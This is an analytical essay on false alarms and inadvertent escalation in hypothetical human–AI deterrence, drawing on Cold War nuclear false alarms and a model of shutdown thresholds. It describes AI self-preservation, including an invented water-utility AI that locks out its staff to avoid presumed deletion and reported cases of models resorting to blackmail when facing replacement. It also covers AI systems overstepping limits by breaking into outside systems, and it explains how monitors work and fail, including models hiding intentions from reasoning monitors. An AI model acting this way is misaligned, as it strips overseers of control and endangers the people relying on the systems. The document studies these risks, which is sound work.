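# False alarms and inadvertent escalation in human–AI deterrence

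## What a false alarm means when humans and AI systems deter each other

Deterrence means discouraging an act through the threat of retaliation. Strategists developed most of the theory for nuclear-armed states. It could also apply between humans and AI systems if a future system could seriously harm people while they could still switch it off. Each side could then threaten the other, but would have to judge from imperfect signs whether the other was about to act, and could be wrong. Such an AI adversary is hypothetical for now, but two invented cases illustrate the possible mistakes.

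A shipping company uses an AI system to run its computer network. One night the monitoring software reports that the system is sending several terabytes to a server abroad that nobody on the night shift recognises. It looks to the engineer on duty like the AI is copying itself out of the company's reach, so she shuts it down. By morning a colleague has learned that the server belongs to a new storage supplier and that the AI was making the weekly backup, but the shutdown keeps cargo in port for two days.

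Elsewhere an AI system runs the pumps of a regional water utility. Its training has left it strongly disposed to keep the reservoirs above a certain level, whatever anyone tells it. The utility schedules a two-hour stop to replace a cooling unit, and a clerk writes the work order on an old template that lists the machine under "retirement". The AI reads the order, predicts that nobody will start it again, and changes the passwords so that the staff cannot reach the controls. Nobody had any plan to delete it. (Words like "predict" and "expect" describe here how a system handles information and acts on it. They leave open whether it experiences anything.)

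Both the engineer and the water system responded to a false alarm, a warning of an attack or dangerous act that is not happening. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which a real attack or dangerous act raises no warning in time. Which error a side makes more often depends on its trigger, the level of evidence at which it acts on a warning. An engineer who stops the system whenever it contacts an unknown server has a sensitive trigger, so she will miss few escapes but interrupt many backups. If she waits for proof of theft, the backups will run undisturbed, but a real escape may be over before she acts. Better monitoring can reduce both errors, but with the monitoring she has, she can only trade one for the other. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles, in effect required more evidence than the satellite provided.

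What a side does when the trigger fires also matters. A pause is a temporary stop, a shutdown is an open-ended stop that keeps the system intact, and deletion destroys it. The engineer's mistake lost two days because she chose a step she could undo. The water system mistook a pause for a deletion and acted before the deletion could happen. Strategists call this pre-emption, which means striking first because an attack is believed to be imminent. If an operator deletes a well-behaved system today for fear of what it might do in five years, that is usually called prevention, and it can happen without any sign of an imminent attack.

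### What a threat needs besides force

In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, the American research organisation RAND argues that deterrence succeeds when the other side is convinced that acting will leave it worse off than not acting. The other side therefore compares two outcomes, and a threat changes only the one it expects from acting.

When an opponent considers attacking, deterrence depends on credibility, the opponent's belief that the threat will be carried out. According to RAND, credibility falls when the opponent doubts the threatener's ability or will, and falls further when the opponent has much at stake and thinks the threatener has little. Operators of AI systems could face a similar problem, because switching off a useful system hurts the people who rely on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this harm to grow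 as economies come to depend on AI. An AI system able to notice that dependence would have reason to doubt a threat to switch it off.

Deterrence also depends on assurance, the AI system's belief that it will be left alone if it does not attack. RAND raises this point about confrontations with small nuclear powers. Leaders who believe their survival is at stake may not yield to threats and defences alone; they also have to be fairly confident that the other side will respect their limits if they respect its limits. RAND was writing about governments, and nobody has observed the same reasoning in an AI system that held real power, but the logic does not depend on the reasoner being human. If the water system expects to be deleted whatever it does, the threat of deletion gives it no reason to refrain from attacking.

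A missed attack reduces credibility because the attacker learns that it can get away with one, while a false alarm reduces assurance because a party that held back is penalized anyway. Operators who make their trigger more sensitive to protect credibility therefore weaken assurance. How much they weaken it depends on how often they are wrong and whether they can repair the harm. A pause that ends the next morning probably does very little damage.

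The threat of shutdown complicates this because it can work as both punishment and denial. RAND distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, in which the opponent holds back because it expects the act to fail, and it recommends backing threats of punishment with visible means of denial. A shutdown that comes in time stops the attack and also takes away whatever else the system would have gone on to do. Denial can't wait for proof as punishment can, because it has to come before the attack succeeds. A human court can take a year over the evidence because it will still exist afterward. Operators facing a system that might lock them out for good have a reason to act early, on weaker evidence than they would like.

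### How a misreading turns into a conflict

RAND defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because each participant judges for itself which thresholds are significant, one side can cross the other's threshold without knowing it.

RAND distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a side knowingly raises the stakes and expects to gain by it, as an AI system would if it cut off a town's water to extract a concession. In inadvertent escalation, a side acts on purpose, but the opponent takes the act to mean something the side did not intend. The utility's repair order is an example, since the managers intended the stop but had no idea that it could look like an attack. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a technical fault or a subordinate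 acting against orders. If the cooling unit had burned out and cut the power, the water system might have reacted in the same way without the managers having made any decision.

Deterrence works only on deliberate escalation, because a threat cannot stop someone who does not know they are escalating. RAND's remedy for inadvertent escalation is to tell the other side where the thresholds lie. This is hard because sometimes neither side knows that a step will be provocative until one of them has taken it. A side may also keep a threshold secret because revealing it exposes a weakness. This second problem looks especially bad between operators and an AI system, since a system that announced "I will resist deletion" would usefully reveal its threshold but also give its operators a strong reason to delete it.

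False alarms blur the categories of escalation. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021), a study of AI in the armed forces of nuclear states, treats escalation as fundamentally a matter of perception and points out that a state might deliberately use nuclear weapons because an early-warning system had misled it. Similarly, the water system changed the passwords deliberately to lock the staff out, although nothing had happened that called for it.

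Johnson also writes that a threatened state tends to respond aggressively, and its rival, unaware of having threatened anyone, sees unprovoked malice. The utility's staff would be in the rival's position. They would arrive to find an AI system in control of the water supply for no reason they could see, and they would be right to be alarmed. The AI system's false alarm would have led to a real attack on the utility, and shutting the system down, which would have been a mistake the day before, would now be justified. Someone could also cause the false alarm deliberately. Johnson considers outsiders who stage an attack so that two rivals blame each other, and an intruder with access to the utility's files could have forged the work order.

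### When deterrence applies at all

This matters only if the two parties can deter each other. For that, each side must be able to hurt the other, perceive the threat against it and have something to lose. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an adversary has to perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They add that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might be caught.

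Today's AI systems meet some of these conditions more clearly than others. They can do some harm. During 2026, AI agents in training and testing broke into outside computer systems without anyone directing them to, though nothing they did threatened a society. Humans can stop these systems, but it is much less clear whether the systems perceive being stopped as a threat or lose anything by it.

The closest look at this is *Deviant Machines*, in which the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) took 18 documented incidents of AI systems breaking rules and asked which theories of human rule-breaking fitted them. None of the incidents fitted classical deterrence, which requires an offender who anticipates a sanction. The consequences fell on the developer, its partners and the victim, and not on the system that broke the rule. There were some signs that systems respond to being watched. One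 model was readier to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. It may adjust its conduct to an audience, or it may only have inferred that it was in a test, and Lemieux and Abouzeid count this as partial evidence whose direction is ambiguous.

The record contains only misconduct that somebody noticed and disclosed. If a system ever held back because it expected a shutdown, no incident occurred and there was nothing to code. The prospect of sanctions was missing from the 18 recorded failures, but that does not show that it never prevents one.

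Lemieux and Abouzeid report two other results that point in different directions. In simulated companies that researchers built for the purpose, some models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked information, so a system can at least act as though it had something to lose in such a setting. When experimenters penalised a model during training for writing out bad intentions in its visible reasoning, it learned to hide the intentions and went on misbehaving. A training penalty differs from a threat to a running system, but the result is worrying for anyone who relies on warnings, because the penalty suppressed the sign that the monitors were reading.

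The main objection to the whole idea also concerns the third condition. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that such a system is unlikely to share the incentives or ways of making decisions that deterrence relies on. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and physical force may no longer constrain it. They conclude that threats of retaliation could not coerce it, and they call instead for close monitoring, secrecy about detection methods (which otherwise end up in the data that train the next AI system) and teams prepared in advance.

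This objection makes two claims, one about incentives and one about reach. The claim about incentives is weaker, because Generous and colleagues themselves describe the system as self-preserving. Such a system has something to lose, even without anything like a human fear of death. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the familiar argument that an AI with the wrong goals may seek power and resources because these help with most goals. Staying switched on also helps with most goals. The claim about reach is stronger. If a system has copies in a dozen places, deleting one does it little harm, and operators who cannot find the rest have nothing left to threaten it with.

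The objection is partly right. Deterrence applies to systems of roughly human power that pursue goals over time and can do real harm but can still be shut down. The philosopher Simon Goldstein considers the same case in his analysis of war between AI systems and humans. There is nothing to deter in systems below that range, because they have no lasting goals that a shutdown would frustrate, and Generous and colleagues are right about systems above it.

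Nobody knows how wide the range is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that act on their own over long periods in pursuit of complex goals and match or exceed the most competent humans in every cognitive field. That definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum, and a system that met it could quickly become too capable for anyone to threaten. But they question whether even the first country to build AGI could completely dominate all the others. If they are right, an AI system acting for itself might also stay vulnerable for some time, and false alarms would remain a problem for as long as it did.

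Some writing on AI also treats deterrence as a relation between states, where a false alarm does a different kind of damage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that states will keep one another from building a dominant AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, first with spying and covert interference, then with open cyberattacks, and in the extreme with strikes on datacentres. A state should expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* that it poses an unacceptable risk, so the most suspicious government can set off the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rumours alone could spark fear and that one side could misread an act of sabotage and escalate needlessly, and they want states to agree in advance on what each step means. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic comparison of the AGI race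 with a nuclear standoff, gives a reason to expect haste. A nuclear state that can retaliate after an attack can afford to wait when a warning is doubtful, but in that model a state that loses the race to AGI cannot retaliate. The model assumes that the winner dominates completely, so the pressure to act quickly would be lower if a lead turned out to be worth less than that. In both accounts the AI is only the target and need not perceive anything or have anything to lose, because governments make the threats and weigh the costs. A false alarm about a datacentre running a consumer chatbot could therefore bring two governments into conflict.

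## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995 and how close they came to war

For decades, governments have relied on warning systems that sometimes reported attacks nobody had launched. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because two senators investigated some of them within months and many of the White House papers are now public. Much less is known about the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995. None of these alarms involved AI, but they resemble the standoff between humans and AI in one respect, because people had a few minutes to decide whether a computer was right.

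### How the American system handled a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the fullest account from the time. American satellites scanned for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then searched for the missiles themselves. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

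Four command posts monitored the warning data: NORAD (the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado), Strategic Air Command or SAC (which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays for submarine-launched missiles, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

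When something looked odd, the posts held a conference call at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers looked at the data together. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference brought in the President, and nobody had called one by October 1980. According to a February 1977 White House table in the National Security Archive's collection, a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning.

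The satellites had to be sensitive, but other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a launch. Hart and Goldwater call it a continuing problem to detect every missile without swamping the system with irrelevant signals. Their counts suggest how often officers had to distinguish launches from other signals. The yearly rates are calculated from 18 months of data.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Rate per year |
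|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | about 2,470 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 98 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | between 2 and 3 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A possible threat came up about every four days, and roughly one in 37 went to the second level, a threat assessment. All four threat assessments fell within eight months, so their yearly rate is uncertain.

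An older count is much lower. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978), President Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the first missile-warning radars began operating in 1960, the last in December 1976. That is about one every two and a half years. Brzezinski did not define a false alarm, but he can't have meant every odd signal. Alarms may have become more frequent because NORAD brought new computers into service in 1979, but part of the difference may come from what people counted.

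### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

The first threat assessment came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, because a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote to Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered a call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

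Odom added that he could have put the President on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision. That seems a fair description of the problem, since reaching Carter sooner would not have made it any clearer whether the missile existed.

Nobody was sure what the radar had picked up. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) thought falling space debris was increasingly unlikely, since the software should have recognised it. But a year later, Hart and Goldwater blamed a falling rocket body. The episode became widely known only when the National Security Archive released *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

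#### 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the NORAD display showed what looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. The air defence command sent up at least ten fighters. The emergency command plane, from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off without the President or the Secretary of Defense.

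The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to a NORAD test of software that simulated a Soviet attack, rather than to a training tape loaded by mistake, as is usually said. The simulation passed into the live warning display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD was running the test on a live computer because it had asked for a separate machine and not received one, for lack of funds.

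Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how officers had recognized the false alarm, in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites were working and showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

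Accounts differ on almost everything else. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews headed for their planes. The National Security Archive headlined a later set of documents with NORAD's conclusion, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown gave his account soon after the alarm, but he had a reason to reassure the President. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, commented that he could not work out from it what had happened, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. The sources agree that the alarm ended within minutes because the sensors did not support it.

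Probably the most repeated story about any false alarm comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff. In Gates's account, which he heard from Brzezinski, Odom woke Brzezinski with a telephone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Odom called a third time to cancel the alarm, one minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President.

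Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates this call to 3 June 1980, but Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), whose text is nearly the same, dates it to 9 November 1979. Brown's report on the November alarm does not mention the call, and Carter wrote on that report that he should have heard about the mistake immediately. The numbers fit June 1980 better, when a fault made the displays jump from 2 missiles to 200 and later to figures around 2,000. Odom listened in on the conference that night and described it as eerie. Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call on one night or the other, but the claim that he was a minute away from calling Carter rests on what he told a colleague, who published it about sixteen years later.

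#### March to June 1980

The alarm in mid-March 1980 involved real missiles, which Soviet submarines had fired in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. NORAD's computers calculated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness and the emergency command plane began to roll. Five minutes later, trackers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) thought the officers might have been able to avoid the threat assessment conference but had been prudent to hold it.

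In June 1980 the fault was in the communications link between the command posts. NORAD continuously sent them a test message to check that the lines worked. The test message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each post. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the mistake.

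A smaller false alarm occurred on 28 May. On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller at SAC nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut off the engines but stayed aboard. SAC's display then showed intercontinental missiles, and after that the Pentagon received a warning of a submarine missile attack.

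Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would follow, and different posts were being shown different attacks. By the times in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, the Pentagon still called a display conference 14 minutes after the first large number appeared, and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. The senators say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the threat assessment conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

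To find the fault, NORAD tried to reproduce the error by setting its computers up as they had been on 3 June, and on the afternoon of 6 June the error came back. SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, and the display conference ended soon after. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, the officers did not raise the matter to the level of a threat assessment, and the emergency command plane did not move this time.

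The engineers who examined the 46-cent chip concluded that it was the cause, although NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again under test. Brown reported this in July, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

#### What Moscow made of it

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the November alarm within days, from American newspapers if not earlier. In a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) forwarded to Carter, Brezhnev called a false signal of this kind "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked that errors be ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that the President had not been told. In its reply, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

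Marshal Shulman, who advised on Soviet policy at the State Department (1979), thought this foolish. He wrote that false alerts were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Washington would surely worry if it heard of a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. His point matters for deterrence because American officers could tell from their own satellites that nothing was coming, but a Soviet officer who saw American aircraft take off could not know that a test program was the reason. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An official answered only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

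A false alarm can weaken assurance even if no one fires, because a precaution that helps one side survive a first strike, such as getting bombers ready to leave, is also something that side would do before striking first.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had overnight command of the bunker outside Moscow where the Soviet Union watched for American missiles. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) bases its account on interviews Petrov gave to the *Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. The number of missiles reported by the satellites rose from one to five. Soviet–American relations were at one of their worst points because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

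Petrov decided not to report an attack. He told the *Post* he had a gut feeling, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He could not be sure for about 23 minutes, until the missiles would have landed. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops.

Nearly all the evidence for the story that Petrov saved the world comes from Petrov himself, speaking 16 and 30 years later. He described what he had thought at the time, and said he believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack and that nobody above him would have objected. He may have been right, but his beliefs about his colleagues and superiors are guesses. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further and claims that only his doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching.

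Petrov's job was to pass warnings up, and he had no authority to launch. Had he passed this one on, his superiors would have had a few minutes to decide whether the five reported missiles were real. They might have launched, or they might equally have done what the Americans did in 1979, which was to look for confirmation, find none and stand down. Petrov's decision removed the risk that they would launch, but nobody can work out from his account how large that risk was.

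The scare of November 1983 arose from a NATO exercise rather than a sensor fault. In the exercise, called Able Archer, NATO rehearsed the steps towards using nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. Soviet leaders feared that it might be cover for a real attack, and nuclear-capable aircraft stood fuelled and armed on Soviet runways until it ended.

According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the KGB and Soviet military intelligence had already made watching for signs of a surprise strike their top priority. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its officers abroad to expect seven to ten days between a NATO decision to strike and the attack. Preparations for an exercise can look much like preparations for war over such a period.

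American officials disagreed for years about how frightened Soviet leaders had been. A 1984 US intelligence estimate listed the Soviet flights and alerts but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. A later secret report, made public in 2015, concluded nearly the opposite, that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". The later report drew on hindsight and more evidence, so it probably deserves more weight, but it does not establish that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike.

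In 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket launched from Norway, and Russia went on high alert. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. As in March 1980, the sensors had correctly detected a rocket in flight, but its purpose was unclear.

### What caused the alarms and what stopped them

These cases have four kinds of cause. Test data produced the alarm of 9 November 1979. A failed component produced the three in May and June 1980. Natural phenomena caused false sensor readings in 1983, when satellites picked up sunlit clouds, and in October 1960, when a new American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and signalled a Soviet attack. In March 1980, in 1995 and during Able Archer, the sensors or spies had the facts right, but people misjudged, or risked misjudging, the other side's intentions.

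The Oregon alarm is hard to classify. If Hart and Goldwater are right about the rocket body, it belongs with the moon alarm, because in both cases the computer mistook a real object for something else.

The cause of a false alarm determines which check will catch it. A second, independent sensor was the best defence against test data and a broken chip, since neither could make a satellite detect a launch. It also helped over Oregon, where the other radars had found nothing. But a second sensor does not help when the mistake is about intentions. Another radar would have confirmed that the Norwegian rocket was there, and more spies in 1983 would have confirmed that NATO was rehearsing a nuclear release. The AI system in the opening example made this kind of mistake when it misread the water company's work order, and a second copy of the order would have made it more confident that it was about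 to be retired.

By his own account, Petrov had no second sensor to consult and relied instead on the implausibility of the attack pattern. The officers on 3 June did the same, since each post saw a different attack. The moon alarm was also implausible, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. This check works well as long as the opponent plans attacks the way the observer expects. It did not help in November 1979, because the simulated attack was designed to look like what American planners feared.

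The alarms over Oregon and in Petrov's bunker ended when the expected impact time passed without a strike, which meant the missiles probably did not exist. Waiting is a reliable test, but only a side that could survive a real attack can use it.

It is harder to say how much low political tension helped. U.S.–Soviet relations were poor in June 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no military confrontation, and Hart and Goldwater do not list the political situation among the officers' reasons for disbelieving the alarm. Petrov dismissed his alarm when relations were far worse. The claim that low tension prevented war therefore rests mostly on judgments about what would have happened had tension been higher.

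### How close to war

Hart and Goldwater said the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had recognised that the machines' information was wrong, and nobody had taken an irreversible step. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since the crews had only minutes to escape a real attack and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before a bombing mission. Brown told Carter much the same about November 1979, saying the errors had been caught before they could spread. Advocates of land-based missiles still rely on this argument. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate findings to argue against former Defense Secretary William Perry and others who warn that such missiles are on a hair trigger.

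The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. As the National Security Archive summarises him, the same alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis that had already made officers nervous. He also thought that the faults pointed to deeper design problems in the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. In the late 1970s the United States added an option to its war plans to launch while an attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, another critic of the American nuclear posture, thought this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that the attack was real.

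The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The senators asked whether those particular incidents nearly led to war, and the evidence supports their answer that they did not. Nobody called a missile attack conference, doubts arose within minutes, and the forces took only reversible steps. Sagan asked whether the same faults would have been harmless in worse circumstances. The senators said little about that, beyond expressing confidence in the people on duty.

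Some evidence supports Sagan. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. Within three months, a different fault caused three more false alarms. Brown was more realistic and warned Carter to expect another, unrelated malfunction some day.

Sagan's worry about Soviet tests can be roughly checked against the senators' figures. There were 98 detections a year of possible threats to North America. If they fell at random, the chance of one occurring during an alarm as long as that of 3 June, 32 minutes, was about 0.6 per cent. NORAD's spokesmen thought its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year. At 2.5 false alarms a year, each lasting 32 minutes, one would coincide with such a detection about once in 67 years. Most faults were probably shorter, which would make a coincidence rarer. If one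 did occur, the officers would have had a good chance of working out what had happened, as they did with the real launch in March.

But the calculation assumes that alarms and launches are independent, and in a crisis they would not be. Both sides would move forces, run exercises and watch each other more closely, so there would be more to misread when people were most likely to misread it. The calculation is therefore reassuring about peacetime but almost useless for judging the risk in a crisis like that of October 1962.

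Hart and Goldwater also noticed an air of confusion after the data turned out to be wrong, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy might create such confusion on purpose. A crew that has started its engines twice in four days for nothing also has reason to trust the next alarm less, which could be fatal if the attack is real. False alarms can therefore make a missed attack more likely, even when what triggers the alarm has not changed.

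### Putting a number on it

Estimating the yearly chance of war by false alarm requires multiplying at least four things: the number of serious alarms a year, the share that fall in a crisis, the share of those that get past the cross-checks, and how often a leader then launches. Hart and Goldwater's counts cover only the number of alarms, about 2.5 a year.

For illustration, if one alarm in a hundred happens during a crisis, one in a hundred of those gets past the checks, and one leader in ten then fires, the rate is 0.000025 wars a year, or one war in 40,000 years. If frightened officers instead let through one crisis alarm in ten, and one leader in two fires, the rate is fifty times higher, or one war in 800 years. Both sets of guesses are defensible, and there are too few historical cases to choose between them. The calculation also leaves out scares like Able Archer.

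The absence of war is only weak evidence of how dangerous each alarm was. The seven false alarms that Brzezinski counted and the four threat assessments of 1979 and 1980 make eleven serious alarms without a war. If each had carried a 24 per cent chance of ending in war, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of escaping all eleven. Nobody believes the risk was anywhere near that high, but that is mainly because of what is known about the checks and the people involved.

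This list is incomplete. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, and the alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret until 2012. When Carter's staff discussed a White House study of accidental nuclear war in the summer of 1980, Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, argued against it, partly because it would lower public confidence and start debates the administration could not win about weak points in the command system. As recently as October 2022, a federal judge let the CIA keep censoring a document about a famous nuclear war scare, according to the National Security Archive's *2022 postings and publications* (2022). Even less is known about Soviet false alarms. The eight months of American trouble in 1979 and 1980 stand out partly because they are better documented, and there may have been Soviet alarms as serious as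 Petrov's that the officers on duty never publicly described.

A harder problem is that the known cases are selected by their outcome. Historians can study the alarm of 9 November 1979 because satellite data contradicted it and no war followed. Had one of these alarms led to full-scale nuclear war, there would probably be no Senate inquiry, no declassified memos and few people left to count near misses. Any list of alarms would therefore consist of ones that somebody caught in time, whether the danger had been tiny or enormous.

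## How sensitive a shutdown trigger can be before it stops deterring

NORAD's officers needed little evidence to investigate a possible threat but a great deal to act on one. Operators who can shut down an AI system also have to decide how much evidence is enough to act. They can't learn the right threshold from the Cold War, because nobody can rerun it with officers who act on less evidence, but a small calculation can show what the threshold depends on.

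Suppose that monitoring software gives an AI system a suspicion score each day, which rises with signs such as strange network traffic or odd requests for access. The score averages 0 on ordinary days and 2 on days when the system is attacking. On both kinds of day, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall within one point of the average. The curves overlap, so a score of 1.3 could come from either kind of day. The operators choose a cut-off and shut the system down whenever the score exceeds it. These numbers are illustrative.

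The cut-off sets both the false-alarm rate, f, which is the chance that an ordinary day scores above it, and the detection rate, q, which is the chance that an attack does. A cut-off of 1 gives f = 0.16 and q = 0.84. Lowering it to 0 raises q to 0.98 but raises f to 0.50. Raising it to 2 reduces f to 0.02, but half of all attacks go undetected. In this model, better monitoring means a larger gap between the average scores of ordinary days and attacks.

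### Why most alarms are false

A shutdown trigger that seems fairly accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a trigger catches 84 per cent of attacks and misfires on 16 per cent of ordinary days, and one day in 1,000 brings a real attack. Over 1,000 days, it would produce about 160 false alarms and an average of 0.84 real ones, so only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

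Even though 189 of every 190 alarms are false at a cut-off of 1, whether to raise it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let one needless shutdown count as one unit of harm, and a missed attack as 1,000. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 1 then leads to about 159 units of harm from needless shutdowns and another 159 from missed attacks, or 317 in all before rounding. Cut-offs of 0 and 2 each lead to about 520, and the least harmful cut-off is almost exactly 1. The senators who thought it prudent to start the bombers' engines in June 1980 reasoned in much the same way, since a modest precaution can be worth taking against a very unlikely disaster.

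The cut-off that minimises expected harm depends heavily on how much worse a missed attack is assumed to be than a needless shutdown. If a missed attack is only 100 times as bad, the best cut-off is about 2.15, and the operators miss more than half of all attacks. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the best cut-off is about −0.15, and they stop a harmless system on 56 per cent of ordinary days. Nobody knows the true ratio for a powerful AI system, and people who disagree about it will disagree about where to set the trigger even if they agree on everything the monitor shows.

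This arithmetic also treats the rate of attacks as fixed, but an AI system that can be deterred would change its behavior in response to the trigger.

### What restraint is worth

Let the AI's continued operation be worth 1 to it, in the sense that its goals lead it to give up other things to keep running. An attack that goes unpunished brings a further gain, g. A shutdown leaves it with 0, whether or not it did anything wrong. If it holds back, it keeps running unless there is a false alarm, so restraint is worth 1 − f. If it attacks, it escapes shutdown with probability 1 − q and then has 1 + g. It holds back if

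(1 − f) ≥ (1 − q)(1 + g).

False alarms reduce the left side, the reward for good behaviour, and missed attacks increase the right side. The table uses g = 1, meaning an attack would double what the AI has, and its margins are calculated from unrounded values.

| Cut-off | False-alarm rate f | Detection rate q | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
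| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

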